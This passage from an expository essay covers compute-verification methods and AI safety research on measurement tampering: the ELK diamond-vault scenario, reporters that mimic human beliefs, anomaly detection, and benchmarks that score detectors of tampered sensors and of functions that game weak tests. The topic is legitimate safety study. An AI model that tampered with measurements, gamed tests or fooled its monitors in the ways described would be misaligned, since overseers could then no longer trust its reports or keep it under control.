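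Baker and colleagues rely even less on outside observation, and treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to six main layers of verification. Three layers use technology at the data centre: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and analog sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

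The verifier would use the power meters to check whether the owner had declared all of its computing. They would first rerun some of the declared work on trusted computers to check that it gives the claimed results. They would then compare the amount of computing in all the declared work with the amount estimated from the meter readings. Suppose the estimate is 100 units and the owner has declared 80. The missing 20 could be a secret training run, or the declared programs may have run inefficiently. To tell which, the verifier has to know how efficiently those programs could have run and how much power they should have used, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

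A sealed power meter has the same limitation as a sealed warhead detector. It can accurately measure the power in one cable while the owner brings in more through another. The verifier has to inspect the building to confirm that the meters cover the whole supply, and has to keep checking.

Nobody knows how well these combinations would work against a determined state. Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested, and that a state could probably circumvent the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

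### The diamond in the vault

The party that controls the scene may also be an AI system working for the observer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that operates a vault to protect a diamond.

1. A program called the predictor takes the camera's view and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards.
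2. People judge whether the predicted video looks good. A model learns to imitate their judgments.
3. The system searches through many possible series of actions and carries out one whose predicted video scores well.

Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. Some would keep the diamond safe, while others would only make the camera show one. The search scores both equally, so the system may choose a misleading plan even though nobody designed it to deceive.

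The diamond can disappear in ways that belong on different sides of the line between fabricated and authentic data.

- If the plan alters the camera so that it outputs a false picture, the data is fabricated.
- If the plan replaces the diamond with a fake, the camera accurately records the fake. This is scene arrangement with a decoy.
- If the plan puts a screen showing a diamond in front of an untouched camera, a version that *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* mentions, the record is also authentic. This is the photographed photograph from an earlier section.

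Signing the pictures wouldn't expose the fake diamond or the screen, but a scale might expose the screen, and a hardness test might expose a glass copy. Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent sensors but don't want to depend on them, because a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that defeats them all. They also think it is dangerous to keep adding sensors while the system searches for ways around them. Their standard is stricter than that of arms-control inspectors, who accept methods that make cheating difficult and risky.

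### Asking the predictor

Unlike an inspector at the depot, the vault's owner can examine the predictor's internal state. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because a screen will be in front of it, its calculations must somehow represent the screen. The owner could try to extract that information by training a second program, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the predictor's internal state.

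People can supply correct training answers only for cases they understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well on those cases. A "direct translator" reports what the predictor's calculations imply about the diamond. A "human simulator" reports what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when a plan would fool that person, and nobody has reliable training answers for those cases.

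One remedy is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the true answers for training. This penalises a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. The second reporter would still fail if the system used a trick based on physics that people don't understand. Christiano and colleagues find similar gaps when AI assistants help people improve their understanding. These arguments show that such training could fail, but not how often it would.

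The Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, proposes checking whether the camera's picture stays the same for the usual reason. Normally, it stays the same from one frame to the next because light keeps reflecting off the same undisturbed diamond. The owner would look for an explanation of how the predictor's calculations produce this pattern in trusted cases, then test whether that explanation also holds in a new case. The explanation fails whether a robber swaps in a fake between two frames or tampers with the camera, so the check doesn't depend on which method the robber uses.

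It might also flag harmless events, such as a jeweller taking the diamond out and putting it back between frames. A more basic problem is that the Alignment Research Center had no adequate definition of "explanation" when it made the proposal, and warned that finding the explanations might be impossible.

### Benchmarks for measurement tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault scenario into an experiment. Each example in its main dataset is a short computer program in which a "robber" and a "protector" change the contents of a simulated vault. Three measurements check whether the vault contains something as shiny as a diamond, whether it contains something as hard as a diamond, and whether the printed list of its contents includes a diamond.

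In one example, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, while the protector has rewritten the code for the other two measurements. The rock is a decoy, and the rewritten code produces fabricated data. The benchmark counts both as tampering and gives a combined score, so it doesn't show which is easier to detect.

A language model first learns to predict the measurements from the program. The detector then has to distinguish real positives from fake ones. All the measurements are positive in both cases, but the diamond is there only in the real positives. The detector has a trusted set of simple examples, in which the measurements are always right, and an untrusted set that comes without the correct answers. Roger and colleagues score it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5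 and a perfect detector gives 1.

Their most successful method uses examples of failed tampering. If one measurement is positive and another negative, something has probably interfered with at least one of them. The method trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads the language model's internal state, to distinguish these inconsistent examples from trusted ones. It then applies the probe to examples where every measurement is positive, in the hope that successful and failed tampering look similar inside the model. On the vault programs, the method achieved an AUROC of 0.93.

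A "dirtiness" probe scored 0.91. It learns to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones and relies on the fakes looking stranger. Exclusion fine-tuning, which scored 0.89, retrains the language model to predict when all the measurements will agree, but leaves the untrusted positives out of that part of the training so that the prediction might come to depend on the diamond. A simpler version that also dropped the individual measurements for those examples scored 0.90, so the method probably works for a different reason than its designers had in mind.

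A score of 0.93 still leaves many errors. Roger and colleagues set a threshold meant to let through 5% of the fake positives, and it let through 3.8%. If the scores of real and fake positives followed bell curves of equal width, that threshold would reject about 38% of the real ones. That many false rejections might be acceptable when filtering training data, but not for an alarm that sends guards to the vault.

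The methods did worse on the other three datasets.

| Dataset | Measurements | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault programs | Shine, hardness, list of contents | Is the diamond there? | Four methods clearly beat the simple ones |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | What an auditor would find in three checks | Did it make the profit? | The tampering probe did best but was far from perfect |
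| Rewritten texts | Three features of the new text | Did the original text meet a certain condition? | The tampering probe beat the simple methods but left a large gap |
| Short functions | Test cases | Is the function correct? | No method beat the simple ones |

The short functions resemble observation gaming more than scene arrangement. In one example, a function that should add two numbers instead doubles the first, but the tests only use 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, so it passes. A function that fails some tests may just contain a mistake, so inconsistent results aren't good evidence of tampering. That may explain why the probe didn't help, although the language model was also poor at predicting these test results.

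Even the vault results are hard to interpret. Roger and colleagues write in one place that no method comes close to a probe trained on the correct answers, and in another that four methods do. They also wrote the tampering into fixed datasets, so nothing in the experiment adapted to avoid detection. Such adaptation could make a large difference, since PercepGuard caught almost none of the umbrella attacks once the attackers had taken it into account.

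Later work tested a related idea, looking for unusual processing inside a model. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one group of names and to use a faulty rule when it contained another. They then tested whether detectors could tell from a model's internal state when it was using the faulty rule. The best methods that could also learn from unlabelled test examples had average AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the method and model. But no detector worked well across all models and tasks, and on non-arithmetic tasks many scores for one model were close to chance.

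These models follow a rule tied to a name and don't tamper with any sensor, so the results are only indirect evidence about the vault. Johnston and colleagues also found that detectors did somewhat worse when they learned only from trusted examples and had to catch the faulty behaviour the first time it appeared. The vault's owner would be in that position, because the first failure could lose the diamond.
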